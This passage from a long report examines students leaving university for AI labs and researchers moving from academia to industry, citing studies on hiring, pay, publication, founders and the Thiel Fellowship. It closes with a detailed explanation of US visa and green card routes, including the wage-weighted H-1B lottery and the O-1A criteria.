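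A degree doesn't guarantee a job either. In *The CS Degree Isn’t Dead. The Entry-Level Pipeline Is*, Jenney (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure of 6.1% unemployment among recent computer science graduates. A Stanford professor told the Los Angeles Times that computer science graduates there were struggling to find entry-level jobs at the best-known technology companies. The same article, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Computer Science Grads Find Their Degrees No Longer Guarantee Jobs*, also describes a small group of students with long lists of achievements who do very well. These are impressions from one campus, but they fit the hiring data.

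### Counting the people who leave

Judging Brown's advice would require knowing how many students leave university for AI work each year and how many of them find it. The closest figures in SignalFire's report cover graduates. Members of the class of 2025 from 20 top American engineering programmes were twice as likely as the class of 2022 to call themselves founders, and 45% less likely to get a job at one of the 12 large companies.

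SignalFire, which invests in startups, takes this to mean that talented graduates are getting around a frozen job market, and some surely are. But "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%, and a graduate who can't find work may write "founder" on a profile to fill the gap.

Good early hires are consistent with very different odds for the students who leave. Suppose that labs hire 40 early leavers in a year, and 36 of them do excellent work. Those results could come from either of these invented situations:

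| | Few students leave | Many students leave |
|---|---|---|
| Students who leave to look for a lab job | 200 | 2,000 |
| Students whom labs hire | 40 | 40 |
| Hires who do excellent work | 36 | 36 |
| Students whom no lab hires | 160 | 1,960 |
| Chance of a lab job | 20% | 2% |

Statisticians call this problem selection bias, because the lab's own choices decide which students its managers get to see.

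To tell whether leaving early helped, we would have to compare the 20% chance of being hired with the chance for similar students who stayed. Suppose 200 equally able classmates finish their degrees, and labs hire 60 of them the following year. Leaving early then cut a student's chance from 30% to 20%, even though nine in ten of the early hires were excellent. If labs hired only 20 of the classmates, leaving early doubled the chance from 10% to 20%.

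Students are more likely to leave early if they already have an offer, a strong record or parents who can support them, so a simple comparison with those who stay would make leaving look better than it is.

According to 2025 SignalFire data that Gergely relays, 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures cover staff of every age, and someone who leaves OpenAI after 18 months may be going to a better job. Still, a student who quits university for a lab has a fair chance of looking for work again before or soon after their classmates graduate.

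### Founders

Founders leave more of a public record than employees do. *25 is the new 30 when it comes to AI founders* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the venture capital firm Antler on the founders of AI unicorns (startups worth more than $1 billion). Their average age fell from 40 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. The average for unicorn founders in general rose over the previous decade and reached 33 in 2024.

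Young founders aren't necessarily dropouts, since by 29 a person has had time to finish a degree and often a doctorate. In an older study covered in Fortune (2021), the investor Ali Tamaseb collected data on more than 200 American unicorns founded between 2005 and 2018 and found that their founders were more likely to have doctorates than to have dropped out. The median chief executive was 34 when the company began.

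SignalFire's *Unicorn DNA* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 founders of about 800 American unicorns in all industries, finds that their average work experience rose from 8.1 years in 2010 to 13.7 in 2025. This seems to contradict Antler, but both can be right because AI companies are only some of the unicorns SignalFire covers.

The rise may also be exaggerated. A company founded in 2010 had 15 years to reach a $1 billion valuation, while one founded in 2023 had two. Companies that do so in two years often have founders whom investors already know, such as senior researchers from a lab. Younger founders whose companies take longer to grow aren't in the data yet.

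SignalFire found that DeepMind and OpenAI have produced more unicorn founders per former employee than any other companies, which helps Brown's case. A student who wants to start a company might do well to work at a lab first, though the labs also hire the sort of people who would have founded companies anyway.

All three studies cover only people who succeeded, so they can't show whether a dropout is more or less likely to succeed. Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford's business school makes this point about his own data in a Stanford GSB article (2021). Nearly a fifth of the unicorn founders he studied had attended Stanford, but many ordinary venture-funded startups also have a Stanford co-founder. Similarly, if dropouts made up 5% of unicorn founders and 5% of all funded founders, they would have been no more or less likely than other funded founders to build a unicorn.

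### The Thiel Fellowship

The Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel started in 2011, is the best-known test of paying people to leave university. It now gives each fellow $200,000 to work full-time on a project, usually a company. Its early results looked modest. By 2015 the first 83 fellows had raised $72 million from investors and sold two companies for a combined $17 million, according to foundation figures in EdSurge (2015). Six had gone back to school.

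Ngo (2025), in *From $200,000 grants to $100B startups*, counts more than 300 Thiel fellows and 11 unicorns with a combined value of over $100 billion. Fellows founded or helped to found the design software maker Figma, the financial data network Plaid and the blockchain platform Ethereum, among others.

Even here, success is very uneven. If each unicorn had one fellow behind it, fewer than 4% of fellows founded one. Ngo puts Figma's peak value at about $70 billion, so if the total counts Figma at that price, the other ten unicorns share the remaining $30 billion. The average of more than $300 million per fellow is therefore almost no guide to what a typical fellow achieved. Lists of successes also go out of date. Press reports often name Austin Russell, a fellow whose company, Luminar, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

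Slashdot's *What Happened After Peter Thiel Paid 271 Students to Drop Out* quotes a 2024 press report that about a quarter of Thiel fellows had gone back and finished their degrees, which would be roughly 68 people. In 2015 the figure was 7%, so early counts of who returns can be far too low. Thiel said that those who returned got much more out of university after starting a company, and that the other 75% "didn't need a college degree". His first remark is a good argument for taking leave instead of quitting, but the second doesn't follow, because people may not return for lack of money or time.

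An opinion article in the Sun Journal argues that all the prestigious scholarships together can't match the business success of Thiel fellows before the age of 35. But Thiel's staff pick people who want to start companies, while the Rhodes scholarship, the article's main comparison, pays for graduate study at Oxford. Comparing business success also leaves out Rhodes scholars who succeed in other careers, such as those who become judges.

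Thiel doesn't think the fellowship's results would carry over to a larger group. It takes about 20 people a year, and according to Slashdot, he told the press that a bigger programme would bring in many who "aren't quite ready". That is a serious objection to Brendan Foody's idea of expanding it 100,000 times. It also suggests that much of the fellowship's success comes from selecting the right people, which a student who leaves university without being selected can't copy.

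### Data that would settle the question

The labs could answer much of this from their own records. They would need to follow every student who received an offer before graduating, and compare those who started at once with those who finished their degrees first. After five years, they could check how many in each group still do research, what each group earns, and how many of those who left university went back for a degree. Comparing only people with offers would remove most of the selection bias, since the lab judged all of them good enough to hire.

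Visa rules create something close to an experiment, because they gave Meera a reason to finish her degree that an American with the same offer didn't have. If there are many pairs like this, comparing their later careers would give some evidence of the value of finishing. The test would be imperfect, because visas continue to limit foreign researchers' choices after they graduate.

Universities could help researchers study students who leave without an offer. They know who takes leave and who comes back, and the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit, collects enrolment records from most American colleges. Researchers could match these records with job histories. The Thiel Fellowship could also follow the applicants it nearly chose, who are a much better comparison for its fellows than Rhodes scholars are.

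*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) gives CSET's estimate of the American AI workforce, based on job adverts and worker profiles that include education. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita plan to study the training these workers had, which could show how many lack degrees. But profiles of people in AI jobs won't include those who left university for such a job and never got one.

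Researchers could also easily count how often labs ask for a degree, because the adverts that Denain and Hutcheson sorted by type of work include education requirements.

Time is the harder problem, because Brown's advice assumes that the next two years will be unusual, and a five-year study of students who leave now would not have results until 2031. Studies of people who left earlier could be finished sooner, but those people joined the labs when AI did much less of a beginner's work.

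## What happens when researchers move from universities to companies

Geoffrey Hinton sold a startup to Google in 2013 and went to work there with two graduate students from his Toronto lab, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The year before, the three of them had won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs, by a wide margin. Their program, AlexNet, was a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. Its win suggested that larger networks would do better still with enough data and computers, which Google could pay for.

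A student who quits a degree mostly risks their own future. When trained researchers and professors leave a university, students may lose teachers, and scientists elsewhere may lose papers they could have built on. Economists have tried to measure both losses.

### Following researchers through payroll records

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. Earlier studies mostly inferred people's employers from the affiliations on their papers, which fails when someone joins a company and stops publishing. Akcigit and colleagues instead used US Census Bureau payroll records, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs and show each person's quarterly earnings.

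Matching papers to census records was hard because a paper gives its author's name and university but no date of birth or home address. The team first searched census records for people with the right name who lived within 50 miles of the university, and often found several. It then looked up the university in the Census Bureau's register of employers and kept the person the university had paid within two years of the paper's publication. If three John Smiths lived near Pittsburgh, for example, it would choose the one on Carnegie Mellon's payroll. This worked for 63% of the author entries.

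The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, when the series ends. The number of AI researchers at universities also grew over this period, from about 3,800 to 12,000, but the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

In the 68% figure, "industry" means any employer other than a college or a business or computer training school, including hospitals and banks as well as Google. A person counts as an AI researcher if most of their papers, however few, are in AI or a neighbouring field such as data science, so someone who wrote two AI papers as a student and now manages a sales team is still included. This helps explain why industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% while its share of AI researchers rose by 20 points.

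The series also stops three years before ChatGPT came out, but there are more recent figures for new graduates. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched 150,000 people around the world who had published computer science papers with their online professional profiles. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 39% were working in industry three years later. Of those who finished in 2020, 53% were working in industry in 2023. Between the same two classes, the share at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%, and the share in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%.

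*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a higher figure, with 70% of new AI PhDs going straight into industry. The two figures don't conflict, since Miserocchi and colleagues cover all of computer science and many countries where technology companies hire less.

### The pay gap

Pay is the most obvious reason to go. The payroll records show how far the best-paid researchers in companies and universities have drifted apart. These are the annual earnings needed to be in the top 1% or 10% of each group, in 2015 dollars:

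| | Universities, 2001 | Universities, 2021 | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 | $595,000 | $1.94m |
| AI researchers, top 10% | $184,000 | $186,000 | $236,000 | $517,000 |
| Scientists in all fields, top 1% | $399,000 | $529,000 | $835,000 | $1.25m |

At the top 1%, the pay gap between industry and universities for AI researchers grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. In 2001 the best-paid AI people in industry earned less than the best-paid scientists in general, but 20 years later they earned much more. Akcigit and colleagues think their industry figures are too low, because the records include stock options only once an employee has exercised them. Bidding between the labs since 2021 has almost certainly widened the gap.

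Most researchers earn far less than $1.9 million. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research earned $158,000 on average in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. The gap grew partly because university pay stagnated. Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021, but most of that fall probably reflects the larger share of doctoral students and part-time lecturers in a fast-growing field, since average university pay across all the sciences fell by less than 1%.

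Some researchers keep their professorship and work for a company on the side. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards, while it barely changed among scientists in general. These figures come from payroll records, which don't include consulting fees, so the true shares must be higher.

### Who leaves

Young researchers leave far more often than older ones. The share of university AI researchers under 40 who left for other employers each year rose from about 3.1% in 2001 to 6.6% in 2021. Among those over 40, it rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Around 70% of those who left had not returned to a university within five years.

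Some of these departures are just graduations. Many doctoral students are on a university's payroll as teaching or research assistants, and Akcigit and colleagues count them as researchers from their first paper. A student who finishes a doctorate and takes a job at Microsoft can therefore be counted as leaving academia, although nobody expected the student to stay.

They also find a turning point in 2017, when Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that year, the rate at which young researchers left for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. The transformer is a plausible explanation, because large firms had the data and computers it needs. But "long-established" means at least 20 years old, and Google turned 20 in 2018, so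 some of the rise may come from Google moving into that category. The same definition would put OpenAI and Anthropic among the other firms, and most of their rapid growth came after the data end.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. A top-cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times more likely to move the next year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. These two researchers differ in both experience and citations, and the ratio doesn't show how common moves are. If the veteran's chance were one in 2,000, for example, the younger researcher's would be one in 20, and most researchers like the younger one would still stay that year.

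Companies seem to find these people by reading their papers. Miserocchi and colleagues tested this with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three main AI conferences, which publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. For papers with middling scores, acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS, another of the three, sent papers to a second set of reviewers in 2014, they rejected 60% of those the first set had accepted.

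Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose first ICLR submission was accepted with rejected authors who had similar scores, education and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six big companies over the next three years by 4.4 percentage points, and by 5.7 points for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students and postdocs, men made most of the extra moves to big companies, while women with an accepted paper became more likely to get a tenure-track job. This is the best evidence here for cause and effect, because referees' decisions on such similar candidates are close to random, but the study doesn't measure how moving affects researchers' work.

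### What changes after a move

Akcigit and colleagues compare researchers who left a university for another kind of employer with researchers who moved from one university to another, matched by age, field and year of moving. Comparing those who left universities with those who stayed would mislead, because anyone who changes jobs loses some research time in the move, and people with job offers are different from people without.

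Suppose Karen and Luis are both 33, work on computer vision, and change jobs in 2012. Karen joins a company, and her output falls from four papers a year to two. Luis joins another university, and his rises from four to five. If Karen's output would also have risen to five at another university, joining the company reduced it by 60%. This is a difference-in-differences estimate.

Researchers who moved to industry published 25% fewer papers in the year of the move than those who moved between universities. The gap grew to 49% after one year, 59% after two and 65% after three. For those who went to industry, the chance of publishing anything in a given year, which had been 65% before the move, was 30 percentage points lower. Their patents rose by 530%, and their earnings rose by 63% more than the comparison group's.

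The 530% rise in patents looks so large because these researchers rarely patented before the move. They averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years, and the rise takes that to about one every two and a half years. They also averaged 2.1 papers a year, so a 65% fall means about 1.4 fewer papers a year, compared with a gain of about a third of a patent. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly a doubling to an eighteenfold rise, while the fall in papers is between 57% and 71%.

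The 63% for earnings is how much faster pay grew for people who moved to industry than for those who changed universities, not how much more they earned. Before the move, the people who later went to industry earned about 37% less than the others and published fewer papers (2.1 a year against 3.4). On these averages, three years in industry brought their pay roughly level. Presumably many were postdocs and junior staff on low university pay, and some of the comparison group were already professors. These figures therefore don't show that a professor who leaves would get a 63% rise, and star researchers with million-dollar offers get far more.

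This design gives good evidence that people publish much less after moving to a company, because the two groups were on similar paths beforehand and the drop comes right after the move. It can't rule out that some people moved because they were already tired of writing papers and would have published less anyway. The sample covers only moves between 2004 and 2018 by people who stayed in their new sector for four years, so it leaves out anyone who tried a company and went back within that time. It has about 13,500 yearly observations, or roughly 2,000 job moves. The figure of 42,000 researchers applies to the trends in pay and employment.

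A second study, by Miserocchi and colleagues, used different data and found nearly the same thing. It compared people who went to the six big companies with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years after the move, those in companies were publishing 57% fewer papers, with AI papers down 46% and other computer science papers down 65%. The researchers estimate that these moves reduce the number of AI papers published by about 1,050 a year. They treat that number cautiously because the people who moved had been publishing more and more beforehand. The estimate is too high if that rise was a burst to impress recruiters, and too low if their output would have kept rising.

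It is harder to say whether the work gets worse as well as scarcer. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that research tends to lose novelty and impact after a move. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies on the subject, their study covers 1.7 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021, and the decline grows with time spent in industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at the six companies were ten percentage points less likely to produce anything that other researchers cited. But they became more likely to produce a paper among the most cited 10% in AI, and less likely to in the rest of computer science.

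Companies look better in studies that compare teams. One study listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that papers by company teams were more likely to be highly cited and more likely to be "disruptive", meaning that later authors cite them instead of the work that came before. This can be true even if each person does somewhat less original work after moving, because companies hire people who were already writing important papers. Companies also choose what to publish, and a lab that releases only its best or safest results will have an impressive list of papers. Following the same people over time deals with the hiring problem, but no study of published papers can account for the results that companies hold back.

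### The students left behind

Hinton's two students went with him, but most professors leave students behind. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched thousands of LinkedIn profiles and found 211 AI professors at North American universities who left, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. Google and DeepMind hired 22 of them, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, while 62 founded startups. A third of the 211 kept a university post.

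Gofman and Jin then counted the AI startups founded by people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. Graduates were less likely to found AI companies if more tenured AI professors had left their university four to six years before they graduated. An increase of one standard deviation in departures, or about 1.2% more of the AI professors leaving each year, was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders. Those who did start companies raised about 20% less early funding, a difference of $1.66 million.

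The authors' preferred explanation is that students learned less about AI, which fits the timing of the departures. Departures four to six years before graduation had the largest effect on the number of founders. These mostly came before the students had arrived, so they never met the professor. Departures one to three years before graduation, when the students had probably already taken a course or two, had no clear effect. The losses were also greatest for students with master's degrees and doctorates, and when the departing professors worked on neural networks, then the newest part of the field.

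Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Startups in other kinds of software didn't suffer, though they should have if a weak local economy had driven out both professors and founders. The best applicants also didn't start avoiding the universities that had lost professors, at least judging by how many winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships enrolled there.

The study is careful, but it measures a narrow outcome. It counts a graduate who joins OpenAI instead of founding a company as a loss, although many students would call that a success. Gofman and Jin doubt that the result comes from companies hiring away would-be founders, because the effects are strongest after a lag and at top universities, which companies already knew about. They didn't follow graduates who never started companies, so the study doesn't show whether those people learned less AI or got worse jobs. The average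 university in the sample produced fewer than one AI founder a year, so the average loss per university was also less than one founder a year. Departures plausibly hurt teaching, but it is hard to say by how much.

### The argument over open science

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* that research and public criticism of AI both suffer when the best researchers leave universities for companies. Companies need a profit, while academics can do research out of curiosity and criticise AI products without worrying about their employer's share price. They also think the companies are wasting their money. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, but large teams, which rely on decades of shared data and methods, tend to produce the most influential science.

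Publication data support part of this charge. People who leave universities for companies publish much less, and the drop is largest in the areas of computer science least related to AI. A company building chatbots has little reason to let a new recruit continue research on programming languages. These studies don't measure independent criticism, because they count a paper exposing a flaw in a company's model the same as any other paper.

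The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* describes a working paper in which Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that companies sometimes hire researchers to keep them away from rivals. It criticises the paper for turning to a monopoly explanation too quickly. A fall in papers doesn't show whether this happens, because researchers stop publishing both when they are idle and when they work on secret projects. The rise in patents is weak evidence against it, because idle researchers don't invent much.

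Defenders of the companies first point to computing power. By 2012 Google was already training networks on about 16,000 processors, more than almost any professor could get, and the gap has grown since. Some experiments can only be done inside a large company, so a researcher who stays at a university may publish more papers about less important questions. This argument is strong for researchers who study how the largest models behave, weaker for those who work on theory or small models, and weaker still for those who leave and then find that the lab spends its computing budget on the next product.

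Companies can also put a result to use much sooner. A better way of translating text can reach a billion people within months if its inventor works at Google, while the same result in a conference paper has to wait until someone adopts it. The jump in patents is consistent with this, though a patent suggests commercial intent and doesn't prove that anyone used the invention. Patents are public, so some of the knowledge is still shared, but the owner can stop others from using the invention. Akcigit and colleagues expect the shift to bring products out sooner and reduce the sharing of knowledge, but they don't assess whether the trade is a good one.

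The third reply is that counting papers misses most of what companies give away. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos worry in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that companies are pushing the field towards too few methods, but they accept that companies produced some of its biggest breakthroughs and pay for popular open-source software that academics use every day. The paper that introduced the transformer may be worth more than all 1,050 papers lost in a year.

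But that example supports both sides. The transformer changed the field because Google published it and anyone could build on it, including the companies that became Google's rivals. That gives firms a reason to publish less, which is roughly what Google DeepMind did in 2025 with tougher reviews and a six-month embargo. The studies of people who moved before 2018 cover a more open period. If labs now keep more of their research private, moving to one probably reduces the number of published papers by more than the 65% suggests, and breakthroughs are less likely to be among the papers that are published.

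Companies could lose out too. They pick recruits partly from their published work, as the ICLR comparison shows, and they train hardly any doctoral students themselves. If universities lose too many of the people who teach AI, the labs will eventually have fewer good graduates to hire. But no single company has much reason to hold back from hiring a professor, since a rival would do so instead.

Schneier and Sanders don't want universities to join the bidding. They would raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, hold down pay for star professors, and offer intellectual freedom and work in the public interest. Their example is Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre. Apertus also partly answers the complaint about computers, though it isn't meant to compete with the largest models.

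Researchers will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite research showing that company jobs that allow publication can pay about 20% less than similar jobs that forbid it. A 20% cut would reduce the average man's pay in industry from $158,000 to about $126,000, closing half of the gap with universities. A modest university pay rise for junior researchers, who make up most of those leaving, might close much of the rest. These changes would make no difference at the top, where someone earning $1.94 million would still give up more than a million dollars a year by going back.

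## The US visas and green cards that AI workers use

A foreigner in the United States who gets a job offer from a company has to check whether their immigration status allows them to take it. Many begin on a temporary status that ties them to one school or employer and later apply for a green card, which lets them stay permanently and work for anyone. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides most of these cases.

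| Route | Who applies | Degree | Yearly limit | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT after a degree | Student, with the university's recommendation | Yes, from an American university | None | One year, or three in science and engineering |
| H-1B | Employer | Yes, or equivalent experience | 85,000, by lottery; none for universities | Three years, renewable to six |
| O-1A | Employer or agent | No | None | Up to three years, renewable indefinitely |
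| EB-1A green card | Worker | No | Yes, with a ceiling per country | Permanent |
| National interest waiver green card | Worker | Usually a master's or higher | Yes, with a ceiling per country | Permanent |

### Studying, then working on a student visa

Most foreign students come on an F-1 visa, which used to let them stay for as long as their degree took. Since 15 September 2026 the government has admitted new students for the length of their programme, up to four years, according to the law firm Edgerton Immigration (2026). Anyone who needs longer must ask USCIS for an extension or leave the country, according to the University of Washington's *DHS Publishes Final Rule Replacing Duration of Status* (2026). Most American doctorates take longer than four years, so most new foreign doctoral students will have to apply for an extension partway through.

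Meera's internship was curricular practical training, which is off-campus work that forms part of a student's course. The university approves it without involving USCIS. But a student who does 12 months of it full-time loses the right to Optional Practical Training (OPT) at that level of study.

OPT is mainly for work after the degree. It lets a graduate work for up to 12 months at each level of education, in a job directly related to their main subject, and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can add 24 months, according to a DHS announcement, *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). The university recommends the student, who then applies to USCIS for permission to work. Someone who uses three years after a bachelor's degree can get another three after a doctorate.

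In the first year the graduate needs no sponsor and can change jobs freely. In the two extra years the employer must sign a training plan and use E-Verify, the government's system for checking that staff are allowed to work. Graduates can't be out of work for more than 90 days in the first year, or 150 days over all three years.

OPT may soon become expensive. In October, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period and $30,000 for any later one. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that colleges would have to pay the fee, which was still a proposal in November.

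### The H-1B

The H-1B is the usual next step. The employer petitions for it, and the job must be in a "specialty occupation", meaning one that applies highly specialised knowledge and normally requires at least a bachelor's degree in the specific field, or its equivalent. (Congress put fashion models of distinguished merit in the same category.)

The labs' relaxed attitude to degrees can make this requirement harder to meet. If a lab advertises a job as open to people with any education or none, USCIS has a reason to doubt that the job needs a degree. The lab can usually answer that most people who do such work have one. It must also show that the worker's degree fits the job, which takes more explaining when a physicist is going to train language models.

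Under the regulations, three years of specialised work can replace each missing year of university, provided the person also has some recognition as an expert. Someone who leaves halfway through a four-year degree therefore needs six years of experience.

Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Employers register candidates in March. If a candidate wins the lottery, the employer has about three months to file a full petition, which includes a promise to pay at least a required minimum wage. The job can start on 1 October. If a winner's OPT runs out over the summer, a "cap-gap" rule lets them keep working until the H-1B begins. The new student rules keep that protection, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026), but employers will have to plan the dates earlier.

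An H-1B visa lasts three years, and the employer can renew it for three more. Someone who has started the green card process can often stay beyond six years. Workers who won the H-1B lottery don't have to enter it again when they change companies, so an Amazon engineer on an H-1B can move to Anthropic once Anthropic files its own petition.

Universities, their affiliated non-profits, and non-profit or government research organisations are exempt from the H-1B cap, so a university can hire a postdoc on an H-1B at any time of year. But if that postdoc wants to join an AI lab, the lab has to enter them in the lottery, because they have never been counted towards the cap. Someone who keeps the university job and works for the company part-time can avoid the lottery, which suits professors who split their week between the two.

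A $100,000 charge introduced in September 2025 applies to new H-1B workers hired from abroad, but not to people who change status inside the United States (Adams and Reese, *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*, 2026). In August 2026, DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265 that would apply to everyone who comes through the lottery (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*).

### How the lottery favours high pay

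Everyone in the H-1B lottery used to have the same chance, apart from the extra places for people with American master's degrees and doctorates. The March 2026 lottery was the first to favour higher pay, under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025). The Labor Department publishes four wage levels for each occupation and area, from level I for beginners to level IV for fully competent workers. A candidate gets one entry for each level the salary offer reaches, from one at level I to four at level IV.

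The number of entries depends on the salary, even if the job is junior, which greatly helps the AI labs. In the 2024 fiscal year, H-1B workers at level IV earned $162,528 on average, and those at level I earned $85,006. These averages cover all occupations and places, and the thresholds for software jobs in San Francisco are higher, but an offer of $340,000 to a new graduate will normally reach level IV.

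If an employer offers a salary range, only the bottom of the range counts. If several employers register the same person, USCIS uses the lowest wage level among them. A graduate with offers from a lab and a cash-poor startup could therefore reduce their chances by letting both register. USCIS can refuse a petition if the employer raised the salary to improve the odds of selection and then tries to cut it.

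Before the first weighted lottery, DHS forecast the odds by assuming 320,711 candidates, with 28% at level I, 55% at level II, 12% at level III and 5% at level IV, for a total of about 620,000 entries. USCIS would need to choose about 94,900 people, because some winners never take up the visa. DHS therefore gave each entry a 15.29% chance and multiplied that by each candidate's number of entries.

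Far fewer people entered than DHS had assumed. The law firm Mintz (2026) puts the number at about 211,600, down from 336,153 a year earlier. DHS's shortcut also fails in a smaller pool because it counts a person drawn twice as two winners. If USCIS chose 105,000 people, the middle of the range projected in Lawfully's *H-1B Lottery Analysis* (2026), multiplying by four would give someone at level IV a 102% chance.

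It is better to work out the chance that every one of a person's entries loses. If each entry has a chance *p* of coming up before USCIS has enough people, someone with *n* entries wins with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 105,000 winners and DHS's mix of wage levels, *p* comes to about 31%:

| Wage level | Entries | DHS forecast | Estimate for March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15% | 31% |
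| II | 2 | 31% | 53% |
| III | 3 | 46% | 67% |
| IV | 4 | 61% | 78% |

So a candidate at the highest pay level was about two and a half times as likely to win as one at the lowest, rather than four times. If USCIS chose 95,000 people, the chances would be 28% at the lowest level and 72% at the highest. If it chose 115,000, they would be 35% and 82%. These figures treat the lottery as one draw, but USCIS first fills the ordinary places from everyone and then draws again among the remaining people with American advanced degrees, who therefore do somewhat better than the table shows.

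The first results fit the estimate well, which implies that 17.6% of winners were at level I. USCIS reported 17.7%, according to SHRM, the human resources association. The share of winners with American advanced degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%. USCIS had published no full selection rates by July, but one law firm told Bloomberg Law that more than three in four of its master's-level candidates at the highest wage level had won, according to *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026). Selection rates across that firm's largest clients ranged from 44% to 71%.

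A science graduate on OPT can usually enter at least three H-1B lotteries. Over three lotteries, a 78% chance each year gives about a 99% chance of winning at least once, and a 31% chance each year gives about 67%. A graduate in another subject may get to enter only one or two. These odds would fall if more people entered. With as many entrants as DHS expected, the same method gives a 53% chance each year at wage level IV and 17% at level I, or 89% and 43% over three years.

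### The O-1A

The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no cap, lottery or degree requirement. An American employer or agent, which can be a company the applicant owns, must file the petition and can do so at any time of year. USCIS approves a stay of up to three years at first and can keep extending it, often a year at a time.

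The applicant has to be among the small percentage at the very top of their field. They can show this with a major international prize such as a Nobel, but nearly everyone instead tries to meet at least three of eight criteria:

| Criterion | What an AI researcher might use |
|---|---|
| Recognised prizes for excellence | A best-paper award at a major conference |
| Membership of groups that require outstanding achievement | A fellowship for which experts select the members |
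| Press coverage of the person and their work | A profile in a newspaper or trade magazine |
| Judging other people's work | Peer review for a conference such as NeurIPS |
| Original contributions of major significance | A training method that other labs have adopted |
| Scholarly articles | Conference or journal papers |
| An essential role at a distinguished organisation | Leading part of the work on a well-known model |
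| High pay | A contract well above what others in the field earn |

Someone with a good doctorate in AI often meets the O-1A criteria for papers and judging before they apply for a job, because the big conferences need thousands of reviewers and recruit many of them from the people who submit papers. A lab's offer can satisfy a third criterion, since the O-1A counts future pay under a contract as well as past pay.

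Meeting three criteria isn't enough, because an officer then considers the whole record and may decide that an applicant with three papers and some routine reviewing is a good young researcher rather than one of the best in the field. Letters from independent experts help if they explain who uses the applicant's work and what for. If the work is secret, the lab has to find witnesses who can explain why it matters without revealing it. Labs that publish less may therefore make it harder for their own staff to get visas.

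Because the criteria are easy to list, people have begun to sell help with meeting them. *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes businesses that help applicants build a suitable professional profile, and successful applicants who announce their approvals on social media and sometimes credit such businesses. Petitions in the wider O category, which also covers artists, film workers and some of their assistants, rose from 20,674 in fiscal year 2021 to 33,808 in 2025, and USCIS approved most of them.

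Johnson Myalil, an immigration lawyer in Virginia, told Chowdhury that a few weak cases had got through but that USCIS examines petitions rigorously. He complained about posts suggesting that people can get the visa "simply by padding resumes". Some of the help offered to applicants is harmless, such as advice on gathering citation records or becoming a reviewer. But paying for an award that nobody in the field has heard of probably won't persuade an officer, and an applicant who is found to have lied about an achievement can be barred from entering the country for life.

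### Two green cards that need no employer

For most employment-based green cards, an employer has to make a job offer and often show that it couldn't find a suitable American. Two routes let researchers petition for themselves, so they can change jobs without starting again.

The EB-1A is for people of extraordinary ability. It uses the O-1A's eight criteria plus two for artists and performers and, like the O-1A, requires applicants to meet three. Past pay counts but promised future pay does not, which makes the EB-1A harder to get for someone who has just joined a lab. Officers then judge whether the applicant has sustained acclaim at the top of the field.

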